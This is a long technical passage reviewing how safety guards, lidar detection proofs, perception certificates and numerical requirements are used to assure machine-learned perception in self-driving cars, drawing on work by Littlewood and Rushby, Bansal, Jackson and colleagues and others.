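An accident is possible only if the main channel fails on a demand and the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main channel does.

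Perfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that the channel is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the main channel will fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If p<sub>A</sub> is 1 in 10,000 and p<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 in a million demands. This value of p<sub>B</sub> means there is a 99 per cent chance that the guard catches all of the main channel's failures and a 1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and might catch none, not that it catches 99 out of every 100.

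The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself.
- The properties that define a dangerous failure are the right ones.
- Assessors have good evidence for both probabilities.
- Assessors account separately for any cause that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement.

Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can provide strong evidence for a p<sub>A</sub> as low as about 1 in 10,000, if the tests match real operation and the testers can reliably tell whether each result is correct. When developers assign ASIL D to the guard and QM to the learned system, a safety argument that gives the learned system no credit in effect sets p<sub>A</sub> to 1. If p<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 100, the bound is then no better than 1 in 100. To get the full benefit, developers need evidence about the learned system as well.

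Doubts about shared causes can contribute more to the bound than everything else. Littlewood and Rushby represent these doubts as a probability C and use the cautious approximation C + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible value for C, which is also the recommended limit for such claims in British civil nuclear systems. Adding it to the example raises the bound from 1 in a million to 11 in a million.

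They also extend the analysis to a main channel that runs continuously while a monitor watches it, which is closer to a car with a guard. In this arrangement, only the monitor causes false alarms. They find that a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect would greatly reduce the risk from missed failures. For false alarms, they call for a much lower chance, such as 1 in a million, unless the consequences are modest or testing shows that false alarms would be rare. A guard known to mistake snow for an obstacle is certainly imperfect in this respect, so its developers would have to rely entirely on making false alarms rare or harmless.

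### When the guard checks the wrong thing

The bound does not cover hazards that the guard's specification leaves out. Suppose the main system faces a million demands and fails on 100 of them. With a p<sub>B</sub> of 1 in 100, the bound allows one accident on average. But suppose 20 of the 100 failures involve objects outside the specification, such as a person lying below the height the guard checks. The guard will miss all 20, even if its code matches the specification exactly. The other 80 failures add at most 0.8 accidents on average, so the total is about 21 instead of 1.

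The important figure is the share of the *main system's failures* that the specification leaves out. This could be much larger than the share of all hazards it leaves out, because the same conditions can be difficult for both the main system and the guard. For example, a person in dark clothing at night is hard for a camera to see and may also reflect little laser light.

Such a guard is imperfect under Littlewood and Rushby's definition, which requires the absence of dangerous failures, not agreement with a written document. If assessors knew about the gap, they would have to set p<sub>B</sub> to 1, and the bound would rise to p<sub>A</sub>, or 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 1 in 100 for p<sub>B</sub> based only on the code and its proof leaves out the possibility of such a gap.

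Perception adds a further difficulty because a monitor responds to a measured property, such as a cluster of lidar reflections, that stands in for a real event, such as an obstacle in the lane. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between the two as a matter of reliability rather than perfection, because it may be good on one demand and poor on the next. For a perception guard, this brings back the original problem with two ordinary channels, whose failure probabilities assessors cannot simply multiply. The bound can cover the guard's braking logic, but not the match between its sensor readings and real obstacles.

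*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". A guard that regularly misses a type of object would fall far short of even this weaker standard.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft monitor that worked as designed but checked the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays when they badly needed them.

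In another case, an attempt to avoid false alarms may have suppressed a real one. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers did this to prevent false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

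The fuel system had a better property to check, and it was easy to measure. For Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby doubt that engineers could have built a much more accurate monitor within that system's limits, and they suggest redesigning the system instead. Engineers may face the same choice with a car's guard if no simple measurement separates obstacles from harmless reflections well enough.

### Making a crude guard good enough

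These difficulties may matter less in the last second before a collision, when a car has so few options that a guard could decide without a detailed picture. But by then it is often too late to stop. On the earlier assumptions about delay and braking, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs 28 metres to stop, but it covers about 17 metres in a second. If the guard acts one second before impact, the car will still hit the object at about 46 kilometres an hour. On the same assumptions, one second is enough only at speeds up to about 25 kilometres an hour.

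At higher speeds, the guard has to act earlier, when the object is farther away and may still move. Swerving also depends on perception, because the guard would have to confirm that the space beside the car is free.

A more promising reply is to build guards for narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a set of conditions a micro-ODD, after the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Their example is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". In the earlier example, a guard used only in dry weather could brake whenever 5 per cent of the lidar points were near. It would detect the motorcycle without false alarms from snow.

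This makes the specification easier to write, but the sensing can still be difficult. At 80 miles per hour, the car needs about 109 metres to stop, so the guard has to detect a stationary object from at least that far away. A guard that works only in dry weather does not meet Jackson and colleagues' definition of sensitivity, unless the car has another guard for snow or stays off the road when it snows.

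A car could carry several specialised guards, with a selector that switches off those that do not suit the current conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but they think its task is simple enough to be adequately assured. Suppose the selector wrongly disables the right guard on 1 in 1,000 demands. If its errors are unrelated to the main system's failures, an average of only 0.1 of the 100 failures in the earlier example would escape for this reason. The number could be much higher if the same weather causes errors in both the selector and the main system.

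Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. They say developers must separately justify combining several guards, and their method includes searching for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Two guards that each work well might still interfere with each other, for example if one brakes while the other relies on the car keeping its speed to complete a manoeuvre.

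Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest placing a learned safety system between the main system and the simple emergency guard. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would eventually detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. The middle system could treat the object as possibly dangerous much earlier and have the car change lanes.

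The middle system's purpose is to make emergency interventions rare. The emergency guard remains responsible for guaranteeing safety, so if the middle system fails, the car may brake harshly, but the guard can still prevent a collision. Learned perception is a sensible choice for the middle system because the safety argument does not depend on it being right every time.

The arrangement works best when the emergency guard reacts to real but harmless objects, such as a box, because the middle system can steer around them. When snow throughout the lane causes a false reading, the middle system cannot steer around it but could slow the car down, which would shorten the distance the guard has to check. At 30 kilometres an hour, for example, the stopping distance falls from 28 metres to about 9. The guard could then ignore many of the reflections that would have made it brake at the higher speed,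 although the trip would take longer.

A middle system also can make up for hazards that the emergency guard misses only by detecting them itself, which makes safety depend on learned perception again. The emergency guard must therefore be able to determine reliably on its own whether space is occupied or empty, even if the learned systems rarely require it to intervene.

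## What has been proved about occupied and empty space

Two groups have proved results about distinguishing occupied from empty space without machine learning. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves how tall an object must be for a conventional lidar algorithm to find it. Jackson and colleagues proved that a suitable selection of lidar points rules out any object larger than the gaps between them. Both proofs are largely sound mathematically, but they rely on physical conditions that roads do not always meet.

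### Why avoiding a collision does not require a class

Bansal and colleagues treat driving as a reach-avoid problem, in which a vehicle has to reach its destination within a fixed time without entering any obstacle on the way. Number the obstacles from 1 to M, and let s<sub>i</sub>(x) be 1 if position x is outside obstacle i and 0 if it is inside. A position is safe when

s<sub>1</sub>(x) × s<sub>2</sub>(x) × … × s<sub>M</sub>(x) = 1

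The product is 1 exactly when x lies outside the union of the obstacles, which is the region they cover together. A controller given only the union therefore evaluates every route as it would if given each obstacle separately. If a cyclist is waiting beside a litter bin, the controller needs the outline of the space they fill together, but not which part is the cyclist.

This step is true by definition, but it leaves open what belongs in the union. Obstacles move, so the controller needs the union for the next few seconds as well as for the present. Bansal and colleagues handle this by computing everywhere an object could reach before the car stops, given the object's position, speed and maximum acceleration.

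A guard that does not classify objects has to assume they can all move equally fast, as with the safety boxes described earlier. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour takes almost three seconds to stop. In that time, an object that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared can travel 12 metres. A guard that allowed for this would brake for parked cars and bollards up to 12 metres from its path. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification is valuable for prediction and planning manoeuvres, and claim only that avoiding obstacles does not require it.

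Once the class is dropped, the guard needs each obstacle's distance, with a limit on the error, and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle. The line is based on a circle centered on the sensor that passes through the obstacle's nearest point. It is the tangent to the circle at that point, and it is as wide as the obstacle appears from the car.

Overestimating the distance to an object can cause a crash, while underestimating it leads at worst to needless braking, so Bansal and colleagues set a strict limit only on overestimates. The guard can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, because the car would hit that obstacle first. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath.

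These requirements cover untested objects, as a specification should. But they refer to positions in the world, while a guard receives lidar readings, so someone still has to show that the readings will reveal the obstacles.

### How tall an object must be

Bansal and colleagues did this for Depth Clustering, an existing program that contains no machine learning. A spinning lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams, and the lowest beam strikes the road nearest to the car. In a step called ground removal, the program joins each reflection to the next one up in the same direction with a straight line and measures the line's slope. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in their test), the program assigns the upper reflection and all those above it to an obstacle.

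Their main theorem concerns an object with a vertical face standing on a flat road. Ground removal finds the object if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- At least two beams hit the object.
- Only one beam hits it, and the line from the last reflection on the road up to that hit is steeper than the threshold.

To prove the two-beam condition, let *s* be the slope in degrees from the road to the lower hit. The slope changes by *s* at the lower hit and by 90 − *s* at the upper one. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, and the program will detect it if the threshold is below 45 degrees. The one-beam condition follows directly from the program's rule.

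If the sensor is at height H and a beam points down at an angle ξ, then by trigonometry the beam's height at distance D is H − D tan ξ. The main lidar in the test was 2.18 metres above the ground. For example, if its beams were evenly spaced 0.32 degrees apart, they would be about 22 centimetres apart at 40 metres, and might cross an object's position at heights of 15, 37 and 60 centimetres.

An object 45 centimetres tall intercepts the two lower beams. The slope changes by 6.5 degrees at the first hit and 83.5 degrees at the second, so the program finds the object. An object 30 centimetres tall intercepts only the lowest beam. The last reflection from the road is about 1.3 metres closer to the car, which makes the slope 6.5 degrees, so the program treats the object as road. If the beams had landed 5 centimetres higher, the slope would have been about 25 degrees and the program would have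 found the object.

With the least favourable alignment, the program is certain to find an object at 40 metres only if it is at least 39 centimetres tall. The exact minimum rises and falls with distance as the beams line up differently, so Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the values:

y ≥ ax + b

Here x is the object's distance, y is its height, and a and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The program finds every object on or above the line. In the illustration, the minimum height grows by roughly one centimetre per metre of distance and reaches 78 centimetres at 75 metres. For the real sensor, the researchers used the actual beam angles and calculated minimum heights below 50 centimetres throughout its 75-metre range. *Synergistic Simplex* and other later designs rely on the same kind of bound.

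The theorem also depends on three constraints:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range, including the road, sends back a reflection strong enough for the sensor to record.
- The object is wide enough for at least one column of beams to hit it.
- At least one reflection comes from the road in front of the object.

The sensor's columns are 0.136 degrees apart, so the width constraint requires an object at distance D to be at least D × 0.136 × π/180 wide. This is 9.5 centimetres at 40 metres and about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. A lamp post would usually be wide enough at 40 metres, but a signpost 6 centimetres across might not be. The last constraint excludes objects closer than 6.7 metres, where the lowest beam of the roof sensor first reaches the road. Other sensors lower on the car could cover that area.

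Bansal and colleagues also derive versions of the theorem for objects with sloping faces, objects raised off the ground, roads that change gradient, and sensors with measurement errors. Small errors make little difference. If two hits are 22 centimetres apart in height and each distance is wrong by 2 centimetres, the measured slope is still about 80 degrees.

### From detection range to a safe speed

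A car is safe from a stationary object if it can stop within the distance at which the guard is certain to detect it. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. Solving for speed gives v = √((at)² + 2ad) − at. The table uses the evenly spaced beams from the illustration, with half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

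| Lowest object the guard must find | Distance at which detection is certain | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, about a brick on its side | 11.7 m | 35 km/h |
| 25 cm, about a person lying flat | 26.5 m | 58 km/h |
| 39 cm, about a small suitcase | 40 m | 74 km/h |
| 78 cm, about a one-year-old standing up | 75 m | 105 km/h |

Errors in the measured distance lower these speeds slightly. Bansal and colleagues allowed the program in their test to overestimate a distance by 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent. With that allowance, the 74 kilometres an hour in the table falls to about 71.

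Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perception Simplex* that, if the constraints hold and the car stays below the calculated speed limit, it will stop for every stationary object of the required height that the main system has missed. For a simulated car with a coarser lidar and an object 75 centimetres tall, they calculate a limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour), assuming a delay of only 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. With the delay and braking used in the table, the limit would be about 51 kilometres an hour.

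The guarantee covers stationary objects and objects moving away from the car, but not an oncoming vehicle or a child running into the road, because either may move closer while the guard is still braking.

Someone also has to choose the minimum height, because the theorem can show how much a given height limits speed but not whether that height is acceptable. Bansal and colleagues imagine a safety standard that requires cars to detect everything at least 10 centimetres tall, together with a road rule that all vehicles and structures must be taller than that. Makers of industrial safety sensors already work from a similar choice, the standard size of a physical test piece.

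### The test on Waymo's recordings

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on sensor recordings published by Waymo, a robotaxi company. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from a set of 202. The scenes included residential streets with pedestrians, city traffic and motorways.

| Step | Number of objects |
|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
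| Left after removing those closer than 6.7 metres | 93,030 |
| Of these, objects the car might hit before it could stop | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Possible misses | 163 |
| Misses left after the authors inspected them | 0 |

The automatic comparison counted an object as detected if the program placed it within the allowed distance error and covered at least 75 per cent of its line on the road. After inspection by eye, 153 of the 163 possible misses were attributed to labels that were larger than the object or out of position. In one example, an oversized label had reduced the coverage to 73.5 per cent. The other ten came from consecutive frames of a single vehicle, which the program had detected but split into two boxes.

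The result fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence of a very low failure rate. The 7,565 objects were not independent trials, because they came from only 16 scenes and the same vehicle or person appears in frame after frame. If they had been independent, finding no misses would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 2,500. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. Without their corrections, the program would have missed 2.2 per cent of the objects that mattered, far too many for a guard.

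The test also did not measure false alarms, which are the main worry about simple guards. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model covers only ground removal. It leaves out the later steps in Depth Clustering that group reflections into objects and reduce false detections. The proved bound still holds for a guard that brakes for everything ground removal finds, but that guard may stop for spray or snow. If the guard filters the detections first, someone has to prove that the filter never removes a real obstacle.

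### Finding evidence and checking it

The detection theorem supports a claim that space is free only indirectly, through an empty list of detections. The list may be empty even when the space is occupied, because a dark object reflected too little light.

Jackson and colleagues avoid this by requiring positive evidence that the road is clear. The main system has to send the guard a certificate along with each proposed action. For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains a selection of lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. The guard doesn't interpret the whole scan, and it approves the action only if the selected points pass three checks:

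- Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the required area to the top.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no farther apart than a set limit.

This relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a person can check a completed sudoku in a minute even if solving it took an hour. Here, the main system has the harder task of deciding which reflections came from snow and which points to use. It can use machine learning for this because a bad selection should fail the checks.

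The main system must not be able to invent points. In the proposed design, the lidar digitally signs and timestamps each point, and the guard verifies the signature and time. Jackson and colleagues found that a simple method could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, although they had not yet added signatures to their test car. The guard's designers must also set the limits on spacing. If the main system could set them, it could get a certificate with a large hole approved.

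Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from the same project, considers whether a faulty main system could conceal a mailbox. The mailbox is 1 metre tall and 25 centimetres wide, and it stands 10 metres ahead of a car that needs more than 10 metres to stop. If the certificate includes any reflections from the mailbox, it fails the distance check. If it leaves them all out, it has a hole where the mailbox stands and fails the density or spread check. Invented points would fail the signature check.

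### The proof behind the certificate

The proof uses a simple fact about points on a line. If a row of points crosses the lane with no gap larger than δ, including the gaps between the end points and the lane's edges, then any segment of the row longer than δ contains at least one point. If the segment starts between two neighbouring points, the next point is less than δ away, so the segment reaches it.

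An object closer than the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block the line of sight to at least one point in the certificate. The pulse would have reflected off the object, and the lidar would have reported a shorter distance. This contradicts the distance check, so there is no such object.

Jackson and colleagues proved the fact about points by hand for any number of points. They also checked it for rows of up to 100 points with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical and arithmetical statements. They did not use Z3 to check the step from a single row to a two-dimensional object, and that step appears to contain a small mistake. Points may lie slightly above or below their row's nominal height, and the published bound includes this deviation only once. If the points in one row are low and those in the row above are high, the gap grows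 by twice the deviation, so an object slightly taller than the stated limit could fit between them. Adding the deviation a second time would correct the bound.

They also wrote a line-by-line proof that the guard's code performs the checks correctly. The guard has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 in the main system. A 2020 draft by Jackson and colleagues describes an earlier guard with 82 lines. The guard became simpler partly because they made the main system sort the points before sending them. The model car ran an earlier version than the one they verified, but they describe the two as functionally indistinguishable.

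The permitted gaps between points determine which objects the proof can rule out on a road. The 2020 draft gives a setting that rules out objects at least 3.5 centimetres wide at a distance of 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres. Jackson and colleagues note that, at the longer distance, this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would rule out smaller objects, but only if the lidar can supply the extra points they require.

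The certificate also covers only a pyramid that widens with distance, because all the lines of sight start at the sensor. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres above the road and the certificate covers the full lane at the stopping distance. Halfway there, the lines cover only the middle half of the lane, and the lowest is about a metre above the road. The car will already have checked the uncovered space for stationary objects from farther away, but a small child could step into it without blocking any of the lines.

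An empty road causes another difficulty, because beams that point into the sky do not return. If a sensor 2.2 metres high has a range of 75 metres, reflections from a flat road cover only about the lowest 1.4 metres of the required area at 28 metres. A guard that required points above that height would stop the car on a clear road unless something in the background reflected the beams.

Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues describe a later certificate that addresses both difficulties in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*. It includes points on the road surface, and the guard checks that these are at ground level. It also requires a point in every cell of a grid in front of the car, with sky and anything out of range counted as points at infinite distance. This lets the car drive on an open road, but it weakens the principle that only a reflection can be evidence, because a black coat that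 absorbs the pulse returns no reflection, just like the sky.

### Confetti and cables

Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar certificate on their model car. In one test, they dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car to imitate snow. The main system left the paper's reflections out of the certificate, and the guard let the car proceed because the remaining points were dense enough. In the other, the main system wrongly filtered out the plastic cables mentioned earlier, which left too wide a gap, so the guard rejected the certificate.

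The confetti test is evidence of tolerance, because the guard did not stop the car needlessly, and the cable test is evidence of sensitivity. The 2021 paper seems to swap these two labels. Richmond uses different names for the same properties and matches them to the tests correctly.

The tests show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often the guard would be wrong. In another thesis from the project, *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing*, Wang (2020) describes the scenarios as simple and the work as a basis for more complex ones.

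Heavy snow could still force designers to choose between false alarms and missed obstacles. Suppose 13 rows of 36 beams cover the lane at 28 metres, and each beam has an independent 15 per cent chance of hitting a flake, the rate in the earlier example. If the guard accepts gaps of up to 49 centimetres, it will reject about 3 per cent of scans, or one every four seconds at ten scans a second. To reject fewer than one scan an hour, it would have to accept gaps of about 88 centimetres, and the certificate would no longer rule out a motorcycle.

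Jackson and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several scans. If the guard braked only after three rejected scans in a row, it could keep the 49-centimetre limit, and needless braking would still occur less than once an hour in this example. But the guard would react a fifth of a second later, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 3 metres in that time. Needless braking may be more frequent in real snow, since a gust can block neighbouring beams together and for longer.

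### Certificates for lane lines

The same approach can check claims that depend on a camera. In a lane-line certificate, the main system supplies an image and two curves that estimate the edges of the lane. The guard first checks that the curves are roughly parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US motorway. It then uses conventional image processing to look for bright lines or edges in the image where the curves lie.

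Jackson and colleagues tried this on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The guard caught several errors in openpilot's lane detection. It also rejected correct lines when paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which was too slow for a real car, and the team had not verified the code.

A more serious problem is that a bright line in an image may not be a lane marking. In one online video, a Tesla steered towards a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook sunlight reflected along the barrier for a lane line. The team therefore designed another certificate that adds lidar points along each line, so the guard can check that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the guard rejected the raised strip. But it relied on the main system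 for the position of the ground, without proof that this position was correct.

Jackson and colleagues regard the lane certificate as inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate, because lane lines are a social convention. A strip of spilled paint can have the same shape and brightness as a lane line, and both lie on the ground. Lidar can show where a surface is, but not whether the highway authority meant a marking to guide traffic. A guard can therefore catch some false claims about lanes, as the height limit did for pedestrians, but it cannot confirm that a claim is true.

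### Where the physical assumptions can fail

Several ordinary conditions violate the assumptions behind the proofs. The consequences differ because the detector treats missing reflections as empty space, while the 2021 certificate treats them as missing evidence.

| Condition | Detector of Bansal and colleagues | Certificate of Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or thick smoke | Detects objects only at shorter range, and may mistake the fog for an object | Too few distant points, so the car stops |
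| Dark surface that returns no light | May miss the object | Leaves a hole, so the car stops if the hole is too large |
| Clear glass or a mirror | May miss the object | May accept a point that appears to lie beyond it |
| Thin pole or parking barrier | May miss it if it lies between beams | May miss it if it fits between points |
| Low ramp | Treats it as road if the slope is below the threshold | May miss it if it lies below the lines of sight |
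| Paper bag | Brakes | Brakes |

Bansal and colleagues account for fog in the safe-speed calculation by reducing the lidar's range. Their rule of thumb cuts the range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A 75-metre range would fall to 7.5 metres in haze, which allows about 26 kilometres an hour. In dense fog it would fall to 75 centimetres, too short for the roof sensor to reach the road, so the theorem would not apply. The rule probably overstates the loss, because it ignores that a pulse also weakens by spreading out, even in clear air. Whatever the exact loss, the guard would need a reliable way to measure visibility before it could choose a safe speed.

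Glass and mirrors are a problem for both methods. A lidar pulse can pass through a glass panel and reflect off a wall behind it, or bounce off a polished surface towards something farther away. The lidar then detects a genuine reflection but reports a distance beyond the obstacle. A digital signature cannot help, because it confirms only that the reading came from the sensor.

Lidar can miss thin objects even when every surface reflects well. The model car's lidar had only 16 rows of beams, and Richmond points out that a horizontal parking barrier could lie entirely between two of them. The hardest shape to detect would be a staircase whose steps line up with the gaps between rows, because it could be large overall and still return very few reflections. More beams would reduce the problem, but the guarantee would still apply only to objects above both a certain width and a certain height.

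What counts as ground depends partly on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10 degrees, a ramp 15 centimetres high and a metre long is too gentle for the detector to separate from the road, however many beams hit it. With a lower threshold, the detector would catch the ramp but might also treat a change in the road's gradient as an obstacle. The detection theorem does not cover holes in the road either, because it concerns objects that rise above the surface.

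The paper bag is a different problem, because the sensors work and the space really is occupied. The guard cannot distinguish the bag from a rock, so it stops for both. Richmond suggests that several scans might separate them, since a falling rock keeps its shape while a bag flutters. The guard would then have to store earlier scans and determine how the object was moving, and someone would have to show that no dangerous object moves like a bag.

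## Attempts to write checkable requirements for learned perception

Several research groups have tried to write requirements for learned perception without defining "pedestrian" or "stop sign" in pixels. They check the perception system's answers against a reference, such as human labels, a simulator's record of where everything is, or the output of a second neural network. Whether a guard could use the requirement depends largely on the reference, because a moving car has no human labeller or simulator record.

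| Approach | What it specifies | What supplies the truth | Could a guard check it on the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | How often a detector may miss people, raise false alarms or misplace someone | Human labels or a simulator | No |
| Human baseline | How far an image can deteriorate before a detector may do worse | Volunteers' answers and labelled images | No, because the car has no undamaged copy of the image |
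| Conservative output | How much to enlarge the region a detector reports | Human labels | It could enlarge the region, but not check that the enlargement is sufficient |
| Perception contract | How far an estimate may stray from the true state | A simulator | Not directly, but it could act on the worst state the contract allows |
| Learned referee | What a system must do when another network recognises something | The other network | Yes, but it would no longer be an assured guard |

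### Limits on misses, false alarms and position errors

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), a team from Bosch and the University of York, derived limits for a pedestrian detector from how a car brakes. They began with a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their car travels at up to 60 kilometres an hour in British daylight. They assumed that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 kilometres an hour each second, and concluded that the car must decide to stop 50 metres away. Braking at that rate takes only 25 metres, and the other 25 metres give the car about 1.5 seconds to react.

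They then set three limits:

- From 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The second limit allows some misses because the camera takes 30 images a second and downstream software ignores changes that last only one frame.

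The detector is trained and tested against boxes that people draw around each pedestrian in the images, so Gauerhof and colleagues also set requirements for these boxes. Each box must contain the whole person and be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would. If a box left out an arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it did not.

The detector performed poorly on JAAD, a public collection of street videos. Its log-average miss rate was 29 per cent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. This measure averages the share of pedestrians missed over settings that produce different numbers of false alarms. The rate was 8 per cent for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels tall, but 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The result for the smaller group matters most for this requirement, because people look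 small from far away.

Gauerhof and colleagues could not test several of the limits. Most pedestrians in the videos were much closer than 50 metres, and the team lacked the software to measure misses over successive frames. The videos also contained no fog, no running pedestrians and no British pelican crossings. Writing the requirements exposed these gaps, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

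SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system, avoids the labelling problem by running entirely in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the system together with a complete safety argument for its learned component. A radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then examines the camera image, and the system brakes if it recognises a pedestrian and some further checks agree. The recognition component has to meet six limits:

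| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93 per cent |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7 per cent |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1 per cent per image |
| Runs of five images within 80 metres | In 99 per cent of runs, no pedestrian missed in more than one image |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 centimetres |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second |

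The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses. This fits the team's view that a human driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract needless braking.

Even the stricter limit permits a fair number of errors. The network processes about 40 images during a car's four-second approach to a traffic cone. If its errors were independent and occurred at the permitted rate, it would falsely report a pedestrian at least once in about 4 per cent of such approaches, although the later checks might reject the report.

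The limit on runs of images is also harder to meet than the 7 per cent limit on misses in single images. If misses were independent and occurred at that rate, about 4 per cent of five-image runs would contain two or more, four times the share allowed. The share would be even higher if misses clustered on particular people. A limit on single images therefore gives little idea of how often the system would fail to notice a person for long enough to matter.

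Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent figure from an example in York's guidance on machine learning rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of deaths. They then checked it against SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests. They took most of the other limits from earlier research, including the work on crossings.

The simulator can check every answer because it has a record of which pixels belong to a pedestrian. The drawback is that the simulated world is very simple, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The team trained the network on three of eight human figures and kept three others, including a child and a construction worker, for the final verification. Borg and colleagues claim to have sufficient evidence for the learned component in these conditions, but stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real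 vehicle.

SMIRK also has a small guard, which the team calls a safety cage. Another learned model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible reports, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. These checks run only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so, like the height limit, they cannot detect a pedestrian the network has missed.

Numerical limits on perception errors are still useful in arguing that a guarded car is safe. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation uses the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and tests against these limits could help estimate it. Developers would first have to convert errors per image into failures per encounter, because one person stepping into the road appears in many images.

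### From a crash rate to a detector's accuracy

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance that sets out six stages of work, which produce 34 pieces of evidence. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that AMLAS does not explain in detail how to define requirements for a learned component or trace them back to the safety of the whole vehicle.

The York case study on lane detection tries to supply that link. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a car that stays in its lane at 31 metres per second (112 kilometres an hour), and they work downwards in three steps:

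1. The car must stay within its safe area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour.
2. The estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 66 centimetres for more than 143 frames in a row. The permitted failure probability is 4.7 in a billion per hour.
3. The lane detector must be correct at least 88.9 per cent of the time.

One format for requirements specifies how many successive inputs a limit covers, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence required. This improves on an accuracy figure alone because one bad frame rarely moves a car out of its lane, but a long run of them can.

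But the third step does not follow from the second. Shahbeigi and colleagues model how errors build up over 143 frames and calculate that the detector needs an accuracy of 97.3 per cent. They then lower this to 88.9 per cent, which permits about four times as many errors. They cite other protections in the system and offline validation results, but do not show how these justify the change.

They also require the mean squared error in position to be below 0.66 metres, but a squared error is in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would correspond to a typical error of about 81 centimetres, which is more than the 66 centimetres allowed in the second step.

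They did not test a detector against any of these limits. They also accept that a low probability of failure does not make a repeatable failure acceptable. If the detector fails every time on one kind of worn road marking, developers have to find and remove the fault, whatever the average accuracy.

Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions. Developers might write the requirements for sunny weather first, then add rain, and continue until the sets cover every condition that affects the detector. This shows where each requirement applies, but people still have to think of the relevant conditions.

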